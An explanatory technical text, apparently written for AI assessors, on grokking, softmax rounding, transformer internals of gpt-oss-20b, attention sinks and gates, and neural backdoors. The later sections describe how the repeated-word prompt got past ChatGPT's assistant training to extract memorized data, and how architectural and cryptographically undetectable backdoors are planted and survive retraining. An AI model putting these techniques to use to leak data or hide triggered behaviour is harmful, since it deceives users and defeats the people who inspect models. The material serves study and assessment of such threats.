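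Softmax turns each score into an exponential and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives an example in which the correct answer has a score of 9 and two wrong answers have scores of −9. If the correct answer's exponential is scaled to 1, the wrong answers' exponentials add up to about 0.00000003. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding that to 1 gives exactly 1, so the computed loss and the gradient for the correct answer's score are both zero. The wrong answers still have small gradients, but Prieto and colleagues showed that losing the correct answer's gradient is enough to stop generalization. When they set only that gradient to zero, learning stalled in much the same way.

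How soon this happens depends on the number format. Barron and colleagues calculate that the gradient disappears when the correct score leads the others (combined into one value) by about 5.5 in bf16 (a 16-bit format), 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic. When Prieto and colleagues used 64-bit numbers for the softmax, their networks kept learning for longer. They also replaced the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly. With that function, networks that had been stuck at chance on addition mod 113 generalized without weight decay.

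The weights grew substantially in those runs, which is evidence against Manir and Rupa's view that a network generalizes when its weights shrink to a certain average size. They had found similar sizes in five networks of the same width, with one run each.

Rounding can also undo learning. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. This average shrinks while the gradients round to zero, so the next step can be far too large when they become nonzero again. On the task a² + b² mod 97 without weight decay, Barron and colleagues saw test accuracy drop from 61% to 23% in one such episode. With a corrected loss calculation, accuracy kept rising to 85%.

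### Depth and residual connections

Manir and Rupa compared networks of different depths, with five runs at each depth. Four runs generalized with two hidden layers, none with four layers, and three with eight. The delay ranged from 20,000 to 210,000 steps in the two-layer runs and averaged 33,333 steps in the eight-layer runs that generalized.

The eight-layer network had residual connections, which add a layer's input h to its result F(h), so the layer outputs h + F(h) instead of F(h) alone. If the weights in F shrink almost to zero, the layer still passes on h, whereas an ordinary layer would pass on almost nothing. Residual connections also help backpropagation, because the slope of h + F(h) is 1 plus the slope of F, so early layers still receive a gradient when F contributes very little.

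Manir and Rupa conclude that greater depth requires this kind of stabilization, but their weight decay results contradict this. The network in the table above also has four layers and no residual connections, and it generalized in every run at three weight decay settings. It failed at 0.002, the value they used in the depth comparison, and in both experiments the four-layer networks never learned their training examples. The failure therefore probably comes from combining four layers with that much weight decay. The effect of shrinking the weights compounds with depth. If the weights of every layer halve, a signal falls to roughly a quarter of its strength after two layers and a sixteenth after four.

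Apart from the differences in depth and residual connections, the eight-layer network was twice as wide as the others and used gradient clipping (a limit on the size of gradients) and layer normalization (which rescales the values in a layer to a standard average and spread). Any of these three could have helped. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) tests layer normalization more cleanly, comparing the same attention model with and without it and using 12 to 16 random starts.

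### Transformers and plain networks

Manir and Rupa's one-layer transformer had a mean delay of 50,800 steps, compared with 45,600 for a four-layer plain network. All five runs of each network generalized. Three of the transformer's runs were faster than the plain network's average, and the other two took more than 70,000 steps. With so much variation, a difference of 5,200 steps means little. When each network used the weight decay that Manir and Rupa considered best for it, the plain network's mean fell to 26,800 steps and the transformer's stayed at 50,800, which is 1.9 times as long. They call this ratio their definitive result, but the transformer's standard deviation was 38,745 steps, so five runs are too few to be confident of it.

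The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture, because the transformer was trained with AdamW and the plain network with SGD. Manir and Rupa suggest that loss spikes caused the transformer's slowest run. If these spikes were the kind that Barron and colleagues trace to rounding, some of the variation comes from the optimizer and number format.

Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, kept the optimizer the same and changed parts of a small transformer, with ten runs per setting. The standard version took 54,160 steps on average to generalize on addition mod 113. Fixing the magnitude of the vector passed between layers and limiting the size of the output scores reduced this to about 2,400 steps, with or without weight decay. Limiting the output scores alone did not remove the delay in generalization.

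A larger step size helped the standard transformer almost as much. Raising it sixfold cut the time to 7,800 steps, close to the sixfold reduction that Kim's formula predicts. At that step size, the fixed-length version without weight decay needed 820 steps. The benefit of the architecture was therefore less than tenfold in this comparison and about 22-fold in the other.

Yildirim's second change replaced learned attention with equal attention to every token. Training and test accuracy then rose together. Both changes suit addition, but neither is a general improvement. When the task was combining rearrangements of five objects, where order matters, equal attention did not meaningfully speed up learning. The fixed-length version failed in all 20 runs, while the standard transformer succeeded in eight of ten.

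### Activation functions

Manir and Rupa compared three activation functions in four-layer plain networks under two settings. Tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1.

| Setting | GELU | ReLU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 256, step size 0.01, weight decay 0.002 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5, 266,000 steps | 3 of 5, 242,667 steps |
| Width 512, step size 0.03, weight decay 0.0005 | 5 of 5, 45,600 steps | 5 of 5, 196,800 steps | 2 of 5, 188,000 steps |

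GELU went from worst to best, but three things changed between the rows, so we can't tell why from the table alone. Weight decay is the most likely cause, since the wider GELU network also failed at a weight decay of 0.002 with the larger step size. GELU's failures in the first row aren't new evidence, because that configuration is the same as the four-layer network in the depth comparison. GELU's advantage looks more reliable under settings that work. On multiplication mod 97, its mean delay was 24,400 steps, compared with 93,200 for ReLU.

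Tanh is an odd function, like the x³ that broke the clock network. Wang and colleagues' analysis suggests that the waves grow early in training through the squared part of the activation function, which odd functions lack. In their experiments, tanh networks generalized poorly, while ReLU and x² worked well with suitable weight decay. Swaroop's three tanh networks nevertheless averaged 99.6% accuracy, possibly because a bias can shift tanh so that it is no longer odd around the neuron's usual inputs. These networks' output phases followed a different pattern, and rebuilding the networks with ideal waves gave only about 1% accuracy.

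The activation function may also influence the shape of the weights. He and colleagues found cosines in a ReLU network, but Swaroop found near-square waves, with most of a neuron's input weights close to one of two values. These near-square waves appeared only with ReLU. In hand-built networks with 128 ReLU neurons, square input waves gave 80% accuracy and cosines gave 75%, but with x² the cosines did better. Training may therefore favour square waves with ReLU.

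The two findings differ less than they seem to. A perfect square wave is a cosine plus weaker waves at three, five, seven and higher odd multiples of its frequency. The first two weaker waves are about 0.33 and 0.20 times as high as the cosine. In Swaroop's widest networks they reached 0.22 and 0.07, so the weights were between a cosine and a square wave. The experiments also used different clock sizes and different shares of the possible sums, and nobody has yet shown which difference matters.

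### Clock or pizza?

All these networks add correctly once they generalize, but they may not add in the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer to add mod 59, one with ordinary attention and one with equal attention to every token. Both learned to represent the numbers as points on circles.

The network with ordinary attention used what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm, which represents each of the two numbers as an angle and adds the angles. Adding them requires multiplication, since cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b, and attention can multiply values from different tokens.

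The other network used the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On a clock face, the midpoint between 11 and 1 lies towards 12, and the midpoint between 5 and 7 towards 6. Both pairs add up to 12, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Every possible answer has its own line, so the network only needs to find the line. To treat the two ends of a line alike, it needs an absolute value, which pairs of ReLU neurons can compute.

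The midpoint method has a weakness. The midpoint between 3 and 9 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 1 and 7, although the sums are 12 and 8. For a circle of frequency k, with w = 2πk/59, the two algorithms give answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is close to zero when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other. Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the Pizza and Clock algorithms apart. When they kept only one circle of the equal-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula explained 75%.

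They then mixed equal and ordinary attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged their numbers in clear circles.

McCracken and colleagues think all these networks use one method, and that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying it out, much as programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures. After they relabelled the numbers so that every neuron had frequency 1, first-layer neurons from Clock, Pizza and plain networks looked alike. Replacing neurons with fitted waves also preserved accuracy under many training settings. But the later layers differed, because transformers needed waves that depended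 directly on a + b and plain networks did not. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also locates the difference between Clock and Pizza after attention, where Clock adds angles and Pizza adds the points themselves.

Both sides can be right, because they describe the networks at different levels of detail. The more detailed description is more useful for predicting errors. With only one circle left, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between the two inputs, while the Clock network's did not depend on that distance. Someone who knew only the method the networks share would not know to start by testing numbers nearly opposite each other on the circle.

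## A transformer language model, part by part

The transformers in the last two sections added numbers on a clock. Language models use the same architecture to predict text. The input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for every token that might come next.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, is a good example because it is open-weight (anyone can download its parameters) and its documentation accounts for nearly all of them. Stronger open models have appeared since, but most have the same basic design. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a total of 20.9 billion parameters and the main subtotals. The other figures below are calculated from the model's layer sizes.

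| Part | What it adds | Parameters | Used for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | A starting vector for each token | 0.58 billion | One row |
| Attention, 24 layers | Information from earlier tokens | 0.64 billion | All |
| Feedforward, 24 layers | New information worked out from each token's own vector | 19.12 billion | 2.39 billion |
| Normalization | A standard scale for the vectors | About 0.14 million | All |
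| Final projection | A score for every possible next token | 0.58 billion | All |

### From text to vectors

A program called a tokenizer splits the unfinished sentence "The alarm rang because the door was" into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list of 201,088 tokens. Short common words are usually single tokens, so we can treat this sentence as seven tokens. "The" at the start and "the" in the middle are different tokens because the tokenizer distinguishes capitals and spaces.

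The embedding is a table with one row of 2,880 numbers for each token in the list, which makes 579 million parameters. The model looks up seven rows and gets seven vectors (lists of numbers). At this point, the vector for "was" is the same as in any other sentence.

The vectors then go through 24 layers, each with an attention part and a feedforward part. Both parts have residual connections like those described earlier, so they add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. After 48 additions, the vector for "was" has to contain whatever the model needs to predict the next word.

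Before each addition, the model normalizes a copy of the vector. It divides every number by the vector's root mean square (a kind of average size) and multiplies it by a learned scale. Without the learned scales, (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.85, 1.13), so the next calculation depends on the vector's proportions and not its length. One very large number can therefore dominate the result. If one of the 2,880 numbers is 1,000 and the others are all 1, the large one becomes about 54 and the others about 0.05.

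### Attention

Attention lets each token take in information from other tokens. It multiplies a token's vector by three tables of weights to produce a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine how much attention one token pays to another, and the values are the information that passes between them. For token i and an earlier token j, the calculation is:

score(i, j) = (query of i · key of j) / √d

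share(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / sum of exp(score(i, k)) over all k up to i

output(i) = sum of share(i, j) × value of j

The dot between query and key means multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the products, which gives a high score when the two vectors point the same way. Each query and key has d = 64 numbers here, so the model divides the score by √64 = 8. The second line is softmax. Papers usually write all three lines as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, as Su, Zhang and colleagues do in *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026).

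Suppose the query for "was" gets a score of 2 with "door", 1 with "alarm" and 0 with "rang", and ignore the other words. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this total makes the output 67% the value of "door", 24% that of "alarm" and 9% that of "rang". The model multiplies this mixture by another set of weights and adds the result to the vector for "was", which now contains information about the door.

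A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, but the formulas above otherwise ignore word order. To account for order, gpt-oss-20b rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. Shifting two tokens by the same number of positions leaves the differences between their angles unchanged, so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are. The rotation needs no parameters and isn't applied to the values.

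Each layer does all this in 64 parallel heads, each with its own query weights, so one head can attend to the subject of a sentence while another attends to the previous word. There are only eight sets of keys and values, each shared by eight heads. In each layer, the query and output weights have 11.8 million parameters each, and the key and value weights have 1.5 million each.

Sharing keys and values saves memory, because the model stores them for every earlier token to avoid computing them again. Half the layers attend only to the most recent 128 tokens, and the other half can attend to the whole text, up to 131,072 tokens. At that length, the stored keys and values take about 3 GiB in a 16-bit format. Storing a separate set for every head would take 24 GiB, almost twice the size of the model file.

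### Feedforward layers and experts

The feedforward part works on each token's vector separately. In its simplest form, it is a network with one hidden layer, like those in the first section. Each layer of gpt-oss-20b has 32 such networks, called experts. For each token, a small table of weights called the router computes a score for every expert. The model runs the four experts with the highest scores, turns those four scores into proportions with softmax, and adds up the experts' outputs in those proportions.

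Each expert has about 24.9 million parameters. The 768 experts in the 24 layers hold 91% of the model's parameters, but the model uses only an eighth of them for each token. Including attention and the final projection, it uses 3.6 billion parameters per token.

A test exercises only the experts selected for its tokens, and each layer has 35,960 possible combinations of four experts out of 32. A fault in a rarely chosen expert could therefore go undetected in many tests, like the extra neuron in the door network.

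The activation function is a version of SwiGLU. Each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth function similar to ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other. OpenAI notes that its version is unconventional, in that it limits the values and adds a residual connection. As with the clock network, an assessor therefore needs the exact formula as well as the weights.

The expert weights use a number format that averages 4.25 bits per weight. Four bits select one of 16 values, and the other 0.25 is the weight's share of a scale that multiplies every value in its group. OpenAI used this format during the later stages of training, so the model learned to work with the coarse values. The whole model fits in a 12.8 GiB file.

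### From the last vector to the next word

The model predicts the word after "was" using only the final vector for "was". The final projection has a row of 2,880 weights for each of the 201,088 tokens, and multiplying the vector by a row gives that token's logit. All the logits are computed from the same 2,880 numbers in the vector, which is why a model's outputs can leak information about this projection.

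Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and a program then picks a token at random according to those probabilities. Before softmax, the program can divide all the logits by a number called the temperature. Suppose the logits for "open", "unlocked" and "broken" are 2, 1 and 0, and ignore all other tokens.

| Temperature | open | unlocked | broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
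| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the program picks "open" every time. Raising the temperature increases the probabilities of the least likely tokens by the largest factor. A token whose logit is 7 below the highest is about 1,100 times less likely than the top token at a temperature of 1, but only about 33 times less likely at 2. Whoever runs the model chooses the temperature, which is not one of the model's parameters. An assessor should therefore test at the settings the product will use, and run each test many times.

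The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. Every token passes through the same 24 layers, so writing more text lets the model do more computation on a problem. A keyword in the instructions sets gpt-oss-20b to low, medium or high reasoning effort, and higher settings produce longer written reasoning. With the same parameters, its accuracy without tools on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, was 37.1% at low effort, 72.1% at medium and 91.7% at high.

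Instructions are also tokens. Special markers show whether a message comes from the system, the developer, the user or a tool, and OpenAI trained the model to follow the system and developer when instructions conflict. The markers pass through the same embedding and attention as any other token, so the architecture does not enforce this priority. Whether the model follows it depends on the model's weights.

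### What newer open models change

Raschka writes in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* that attention and the memory for stored keys and values become the main constraints when reasoning models and agents keep long texts in context. Many recent changes reduce the computation or memory required. The table compares gpt-oss-20b with two models from November 2026, using data from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

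| | gpt-oss-20b | Inkling 2 Mini | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 20.9 billion | 26.4 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Share active per token | 17% | 13% | 3.7% |
| Experts used per layer | 4 of 32 | 8 of 128 | 16 of 896, plus 2 always used |
| Distinct layers | 24 | 24 | 93 |
| Longest text (tokens) | 131,072 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Layers that can attend to the whole text | 1 in 2 | 1 in 6 | None |

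Kimi K3.1 Pro replaces the growing store of keys and values with a fixed-size summary in 69 of its layers, and updates that summary at each token. In the other 24 layers, a small component selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens at each step, about 0.2% of a million-token text, and attention uses only those. This selector is a new component for assessors to test, because a safety instruction early in a long text has little effect in a layer that does not select it.

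Inkling 2 Mini runs its 12 middle layers three times with the same weights, so a pass through its 24 layers takes 48 steps. GLM-5.4, another model from November 2026, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice. In designs like these, the calculation takes more steps than there are layers in the file, and changing one weight in a repeated layer affects every step that uses it.

Both models in the table also put gates on their attention layers. The reason for them is a side effect of softmax.

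### Attention that has to go somewhere

A head's softmax shares add up to one, so it must always attend to something. Many heads have specialized functions that are rarely needed. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) gives examples that other researchers found, including a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and one in Llama 2-7B that is active on computer code but dormant on Wikipedia text. The alarm sentence has no apostrophe, but an apostrophe head would still have to distribute all its attention among the seven words.

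Most models solve this by attending to a token that contributes little, usually the first one. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Su and colleagues report that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads. The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it. It can attend only to itself, so its vector stays the same whatever text follows. Many models also begin every text with a start marker that has no meaning of its own.

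In the earlier example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave three words shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a start marker with a score of 4 is added as a sink, it takes a share of 0.83 and leaves the words with 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. The words' shares stay in the same proportions but now total only 0.17. If the marker's value vector is close to zero, the head's output shrinks to about 17% of its former size, and the higher the marker's score, the smaller the output.

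In gpt-oss-20b, the attention sink is part of the architecture. Each head has one learned number that enters the softmax denominator as if there were an extra token with that score and a value of zero. The model has 1,536 of these numbers among its 20.9 billion parameters.

Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, measured how much attention they absorb on Wikipedia passages. In the layers with a 128-token window, 48% of attention went to the built-in sink and 0.3% to the first token. In the layers that can reach the whole text, the sink took 34%. In six of those 12 layers, the first token still received between 9% and 17%, but its value vectors there were normal-sized or larger, so the model was probably using it for information. The layer averages of the learned sink scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.1, so the example's score of 4 is near the top of the real range.

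Wang also trained small models with and without such a sink. At 350 million parameters, the ordinary model put 11% of its attention on the first token, and that token's value vectors were about a third of the usual length. The model with a built-in sink put 0.7% on the first token and 53% on the sink. The built-in sink improved prediction only slightly, which suggests that the first token serves quite well as a sink in ordinary models.

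The built-in sink helped more when Wang corrupted two 124-million-parameter models by adding unrelated material to the weakest quarter of their value vectors. At a moderate dose, the loss rose by 0.110 in the ordinary model and by 0.021 in the one with a sink, which had less of its attention on the corrupted vectors. At the highest dose, both models broke down. These figures come from one training run of each model. The corruption was random, so the results don't show that a sink would stop a deliberate attack.

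### When a sink is unavoidable

Ran-Milo proved that, for at least one kind of task, this widespread behavior is not an accident of training. The task imitates what the specialized heads described above do. The network must output zero at every token except a special trigger token, where it must output the average of the contents of all the tokens so far, excluding the start marker.

Suppose a sequence has a start marker with content 0, two ordinary tokens with contents 4 and 2, and a trigger with content 6. The correct outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 4, where the last is the average of 4, 2 and 6. If each value vector is a copy of the token's content, the output at the third token is 4 times its share for the second token plus 2 times its share for itself. Shares cannot be negative, so this output is zero only if both tokens get a share of zero and the start marker gets a share of one.

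The network can't also get zero by shrinking the value vectors of ordinary tokens, because the trigger uses the same value weights and needs those vectors' contents to compute the average. Ran-Milo's proof rules this out in general. In a network with one attention layer, as the worst error on the task approaches zero, the start marker's share of attention at every token other than the trigger must approach one, except on a vanishingly small fraction of sequences. With several layers, the proof guarantees only a sink in at least one layer at some token.

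ReLU attention can do the task perfectly without a sink. It replaces softmax with ReLU and divides by the number of tokens after the start marker, so the shares no longer have to add up to one. When there is no trigger, every score can be zero or negative, so the output is exactly zero. At the trigger, every token after the start marker can get a score of 1, so the output in the example is (4 + 2 + 6)/3 = 4. Ran-Milo trained both kinds of network, and sinks formed only with softmax.

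The proof concerns networks made only of attention layers, on one artificial task, so it does not show that every sink in a real language model is necessary. It also applies to any form of attention in which the shares always add up to at least some fixed amount and adding a token never raises another token's share. It does not cover the built-in sink of gpt-oss-20b, because the shares of the real tokens can add up to almost zero.

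The training objective also affects the attention sink. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained networks of about a million parameters to look up a value somewhere in a sequence. When the loss covered only the answer, the first token got 4.9% of attention. When the networks also had to predict every token in the sequence, the first token got 31.6%, although the networks were no better at the lookup. The researchers conclude that the objective produces the sink and the architecture does not, but the architecture matters too, because Ran-Milo's networks shared an objective and differed only in their attention.

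### Gates shrink extreme values, but the sink may remain

Sinks often occur together with extreme activations, a few numbers inside the network that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. Normalization explains part of the connection. As in the example with the value of 1,000, an extreme number makes the rest of the vector almost vanish, so the sink token gives nearly the same key whatever the text. (Some of these extremes depend on a single weight, which is the subject of a later section.)

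A gate is another way to let a head output nothing. It multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current token's vector. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested several kinds of gate in models with 15 billion parameters.

| Gate | Largest activation (average over layers) | Attention on the first token |
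|---|---|---|
| None | 1,053 | 46.7% |
| On the output, separate for each head | 94 | 4.8% |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 286 | 30.1% |
| On the values | 125 | 29.7% |
| On the output, the same for every input | 471 | 36.4% |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 892 | 45.1% |

The first gate almost removes both the extreme activations and the sink. The gate on the values shrinks the extreme activations nearly as much, but the first token still gets almost 30% of the attention, so a sink can exist without extreme activations. The last gate, which cannot close more than halfway, changes little.

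Wang explains that the gate's position matters because it determines which token controls the gate. A gate on the values depends only on the token that supplies the information. It can make the first token's value harmless, but the head must still distribute its attention among the tokens, even when it has nothing useful to add. In Wang's model with 124 million parameters, one such gate left 7.1% of attention on the first token, compared with 6.0% in the ordinary model. A gate on the output depends on the token that receives the information, so it can switch the head off when that token doesn't need it.

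Even a well-placed gate must learn to close during training. When Rizwan and colleagues added an output gate to their small networks, the largest activations fell from 74.9 to 36.2. The first token's share of attention fell from 31.6% to 26.1%, but they called this result inconclusive because the share had varied between 8.9% and 45.5% across runs of the ungated network. Their gates averaged 0.69 after a short training run, while those of Qiu and colleagues averaged 0.12. An assessor who sees a gate in a model's architecture should therefore measure whether the attention sink is gone.

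Qiu and colleagues also found that gated models trained more stably and handled long texts better. After they extended two models' context to 128,000 tokens, the gated one scored 58.8 on a test of long texts and the ungated one 31.7. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, report that the open model Qwen3-Next uses the method. They also found that the gate weakens patterns aligned with the sink more than other patterns, rather than shrinking the whole output evenly.

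### Why models fail to repeat a word

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word many times could make it drift into unrelated text, some of which came from its training data. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this kind of failure in several open models to the mechanism that creates attention sinks.

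In LLaMA-2, the sink forms in two stages. In the first attention layer, some heads attend to any token other than the current one. The first token has no others to attend to, so it attends to itself, which gives its vector a recognizable mark. Then a neuron in an early feedforward layer responds to the mark by adding very large numbers to the vector. Later layers use that token as the sink.

Repeating one word many times produces the same mark. Attention outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and in the first layer these do not depend on position, so averaging the vectors for 500 copies of "poem" gives the vector for one "poem". If a five-token instruction comes before the 500 copies and all the scores are equal, the copies get 500/505 of the attention, or 99%. The last "poem" therefore gets almost the same vector as a single "poem" at the start of a text. The neuron responds to it,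 and later layers give it far too much attention. Yona and colleagues proved that the two vectors converge as the number of copies grows.

Creating a sink took about 450 repeats in LLaMA-1, 1,000 in LLaMA-2, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. When the researchers switched off the neurons they had identified, the extreme values shrank for both the first token and the repeated tokens, which is good evidence that they share a cause. But the explanation is incomplete, because some words never created a sink in LLaMA-2 and the first attention layer worked differently in the other models.

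Blocking repeated words would be an unreliable defence. Because some heads treat whole groups of tokens alike, Yona and colleagues could create extra sinks with different words from the same group. They proposed holding the sink neuron at an ordinary value for every token after the first. This changed LLaMA-2's scores on five standard tests by between −0.18 and +0.97 points. Mistral's scores fell on all five, by 0.48 to 1.11 points. The researchers call these effects negligible, though Mistral's losses are consistent. None of the models they studied had a built-in sink or an output gate, so whether those designs prevent the failure remains untested.

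The failure was a security problem because it let people extract training data just by typing a prompt. Models memorize some of their training text, which may include private or copyrighted material. OpenAI had further trained ChatGPT to behave as an assistant, and models trained this way may not continue a memorized passage when asked directly. Repeating a word got around that training, which shows that the passages were still stored in the parameters. A model's refusal to reproduce a text is therefore poor evidence that the model has not memorized it.

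How a false sink leads to memorized text is still unclear. Yona and colleagues give an example from Pythia-12B, a model with public training data. After 50 repeats of the word "as", it produced a passage about 3D printing that closely paraphrased a web page in that data. A paraphrase is weaker evidence of memorization than an exact copy. Yona and colleagues also did not measure how often such leaks occur.

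## A network design that keeps a hidden behaviour through retraining

The repeated-word failure was accidental, but an attacker can also build a weakness into a network on purpose. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a small pattern in the corner of a photograph. The network behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

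An attacker can plant a backdoor in a network's training data, weights or architecture. Poisoned training data pair the trigger with wrong labels, and the network learns the connection. An attacker with access to a trained model can change its weights directly. An attacker can also alter the architecture and publish the design for others to train.

| Where the attacker acts | Where the backdoor ends up | What removes it | What can leave it in place |
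|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Weights | Resetting the weights and retraining on clean data | Retraining on the same poisoned data |
| Weights | Weights | Resetting the weights and retraining | A little further training |
| Architecture | The network's formula | Rebuilding the network from a trusted definition | Full retraining of the same design |

### A path that training cannot change

Retraining may not remove a hidden behaviour, although it would remove the one in the door network from the first section. There, an extra neuron stayed at zero whenever each sensor read 0 or 1, but added 50 to the output for readings of 1 and 1.5. Its weights and bias were parameters, so resetting all the parameters and training again would erase them.

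Now suppose the designer writes the same calculation into the network's formula with fixed numbers. Training cannot change those numbers. It also doesn't adjust the weights to compensate for them, because the calculation gives zero for all four training examples and so doesn't affect the loss. Whatever weights the network learns, the calculation still adds 50 to the output when the readings are 1 and 1.5. The output is then 49.5 with the weights of the first door network and 50.5 with those of the second.

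Architectural backdoors in larger networks use the same principle. A fixed part of the network computes a value that is near zero for ordinary inputs and large when the trigger is present. A connection carries this value to a later layer, where it overwhelms the normal calculation. The fixed part usually reads the raw input, because the attacker cannot predict what the values in the middle layers will mean after someone else trains the network.

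### What happened after retraining

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues first demonstrated such a design with image classifiers in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022). Their trigger was a three-by-three-pixel checkerboard in the bottom left corner of the image. For comparison, they made one backdoor with poisoned data and another by editing a trained network's weights.

In one test, the attacker supplied a network that recognised German traffic signs, and the user trained it further on Belgian ones. The architectural backdoor kept working, while the one made by editing weights disappeared after a single pass through the new data and the one made by poisoning data faded gradually.

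In a harder test, the attacker supplied a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes. The user kept only the design, reset every weight and trained the network to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities. The researchers repeated the training 50 times. The trigger had no more effect on networks that had once had a weight-based backdoor than on networks that had never had one. In networks with the architectural backdoor, the trigger reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. In the examples shown, the network identified every face with the trigger as Will Smith.

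This first design slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary images, and the attacker could cause errors but not choose which wrong answer the network gave. If ordinary images sometimes set off the detector, training could also adjust the weights to cancel its effect.

In *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) overcame most of these problems. They built 12 types of architectural backdoor into ResNet18, a common image classifier, and trained the networks on CIFAR-10. All 12 worked in every attempt without reducing ordinary accuracy, and half let the attacker choose which wrong answer the network gave. When the researchers trained networks with and without a backdoor from the same random start, the final weights were identical to the last bit. A hash of the weights would therefore not reveal the backdoor, just as it would not reveal the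 change from ReLU to x³ in the clock network.

A survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* by Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), credits Langford and colleagues with a larger test, in which they reset all the weights and retrained the network on clean images from ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs. The survey reports that the architectural backdoor then worked in 96.2% of attempts, compared with under 2% for a weight-based one. The 2024 version of Langford and colleagues' paper does not include these figures or any retraining on ImageNet.

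The figures may come from a later version or from different work, since the survey also credits the security company HiddenLayer with a backdoor that survived ImageNet retraining. The survey also reports that Bober-Irizar and colleagues cut their backdoor's success rate from 100% to 2% by removing the extra path, but their 2022 paper has no such result. Assessors should not rely on the 96.2% figure until someone traces it. Even without it, the face recognition experiment shows that an architectural backdoor can survive a complete reset, though only in a small image classifier.

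### When inspecting the weights cannot help

Resetting the weights removes a backdoor stored in them, but it also discards everything the network has learned. Users would rather inspect the weights and retrain only if they find something wrong. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that for some networks no efficient inspection can find the backdoor. They give the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. The supplier could secretly tell paying applicants how to guarantee approval with a tiny change to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount.

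One of the paper's theorems shows that an attacker can alter any classifier by adding a component that responds only to inputs containing a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. If one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, then no efficient method can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original without the key. This holds even for someone who can read the whole network, though they might notice the added component, because the construction doesn't hide it.

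Another theorem shows that the backdoor can be hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It covers networks with one hidden layer, where the first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient method can distinguish the resulting network from one made without tampering, if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Post-quantum cryptography relies on similar assumptions. A version for ReLU networks assumes instead that it is hard to find a faint, sparse pattern in random data.

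The full-access theorem does not cover networks in which training adjusts every layer, as it does in most language models. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor hidden in random starting weights could survive such training.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out another weakness of the lattice version in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. People without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the secret one, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage.

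The paper's own construction does give the owner an advantage and works in networks with many layers, but its effect is different. Adding a secret pattern changes the input substantially but barely changes the output, so the network treats two different inputs as nearly the same. An attacker could use this to cause a false match or avoid detection.

In this construction, the first layer must be a fixed random table of weights that turns n numbers into m numbers, where m is smaller than n. The later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range.

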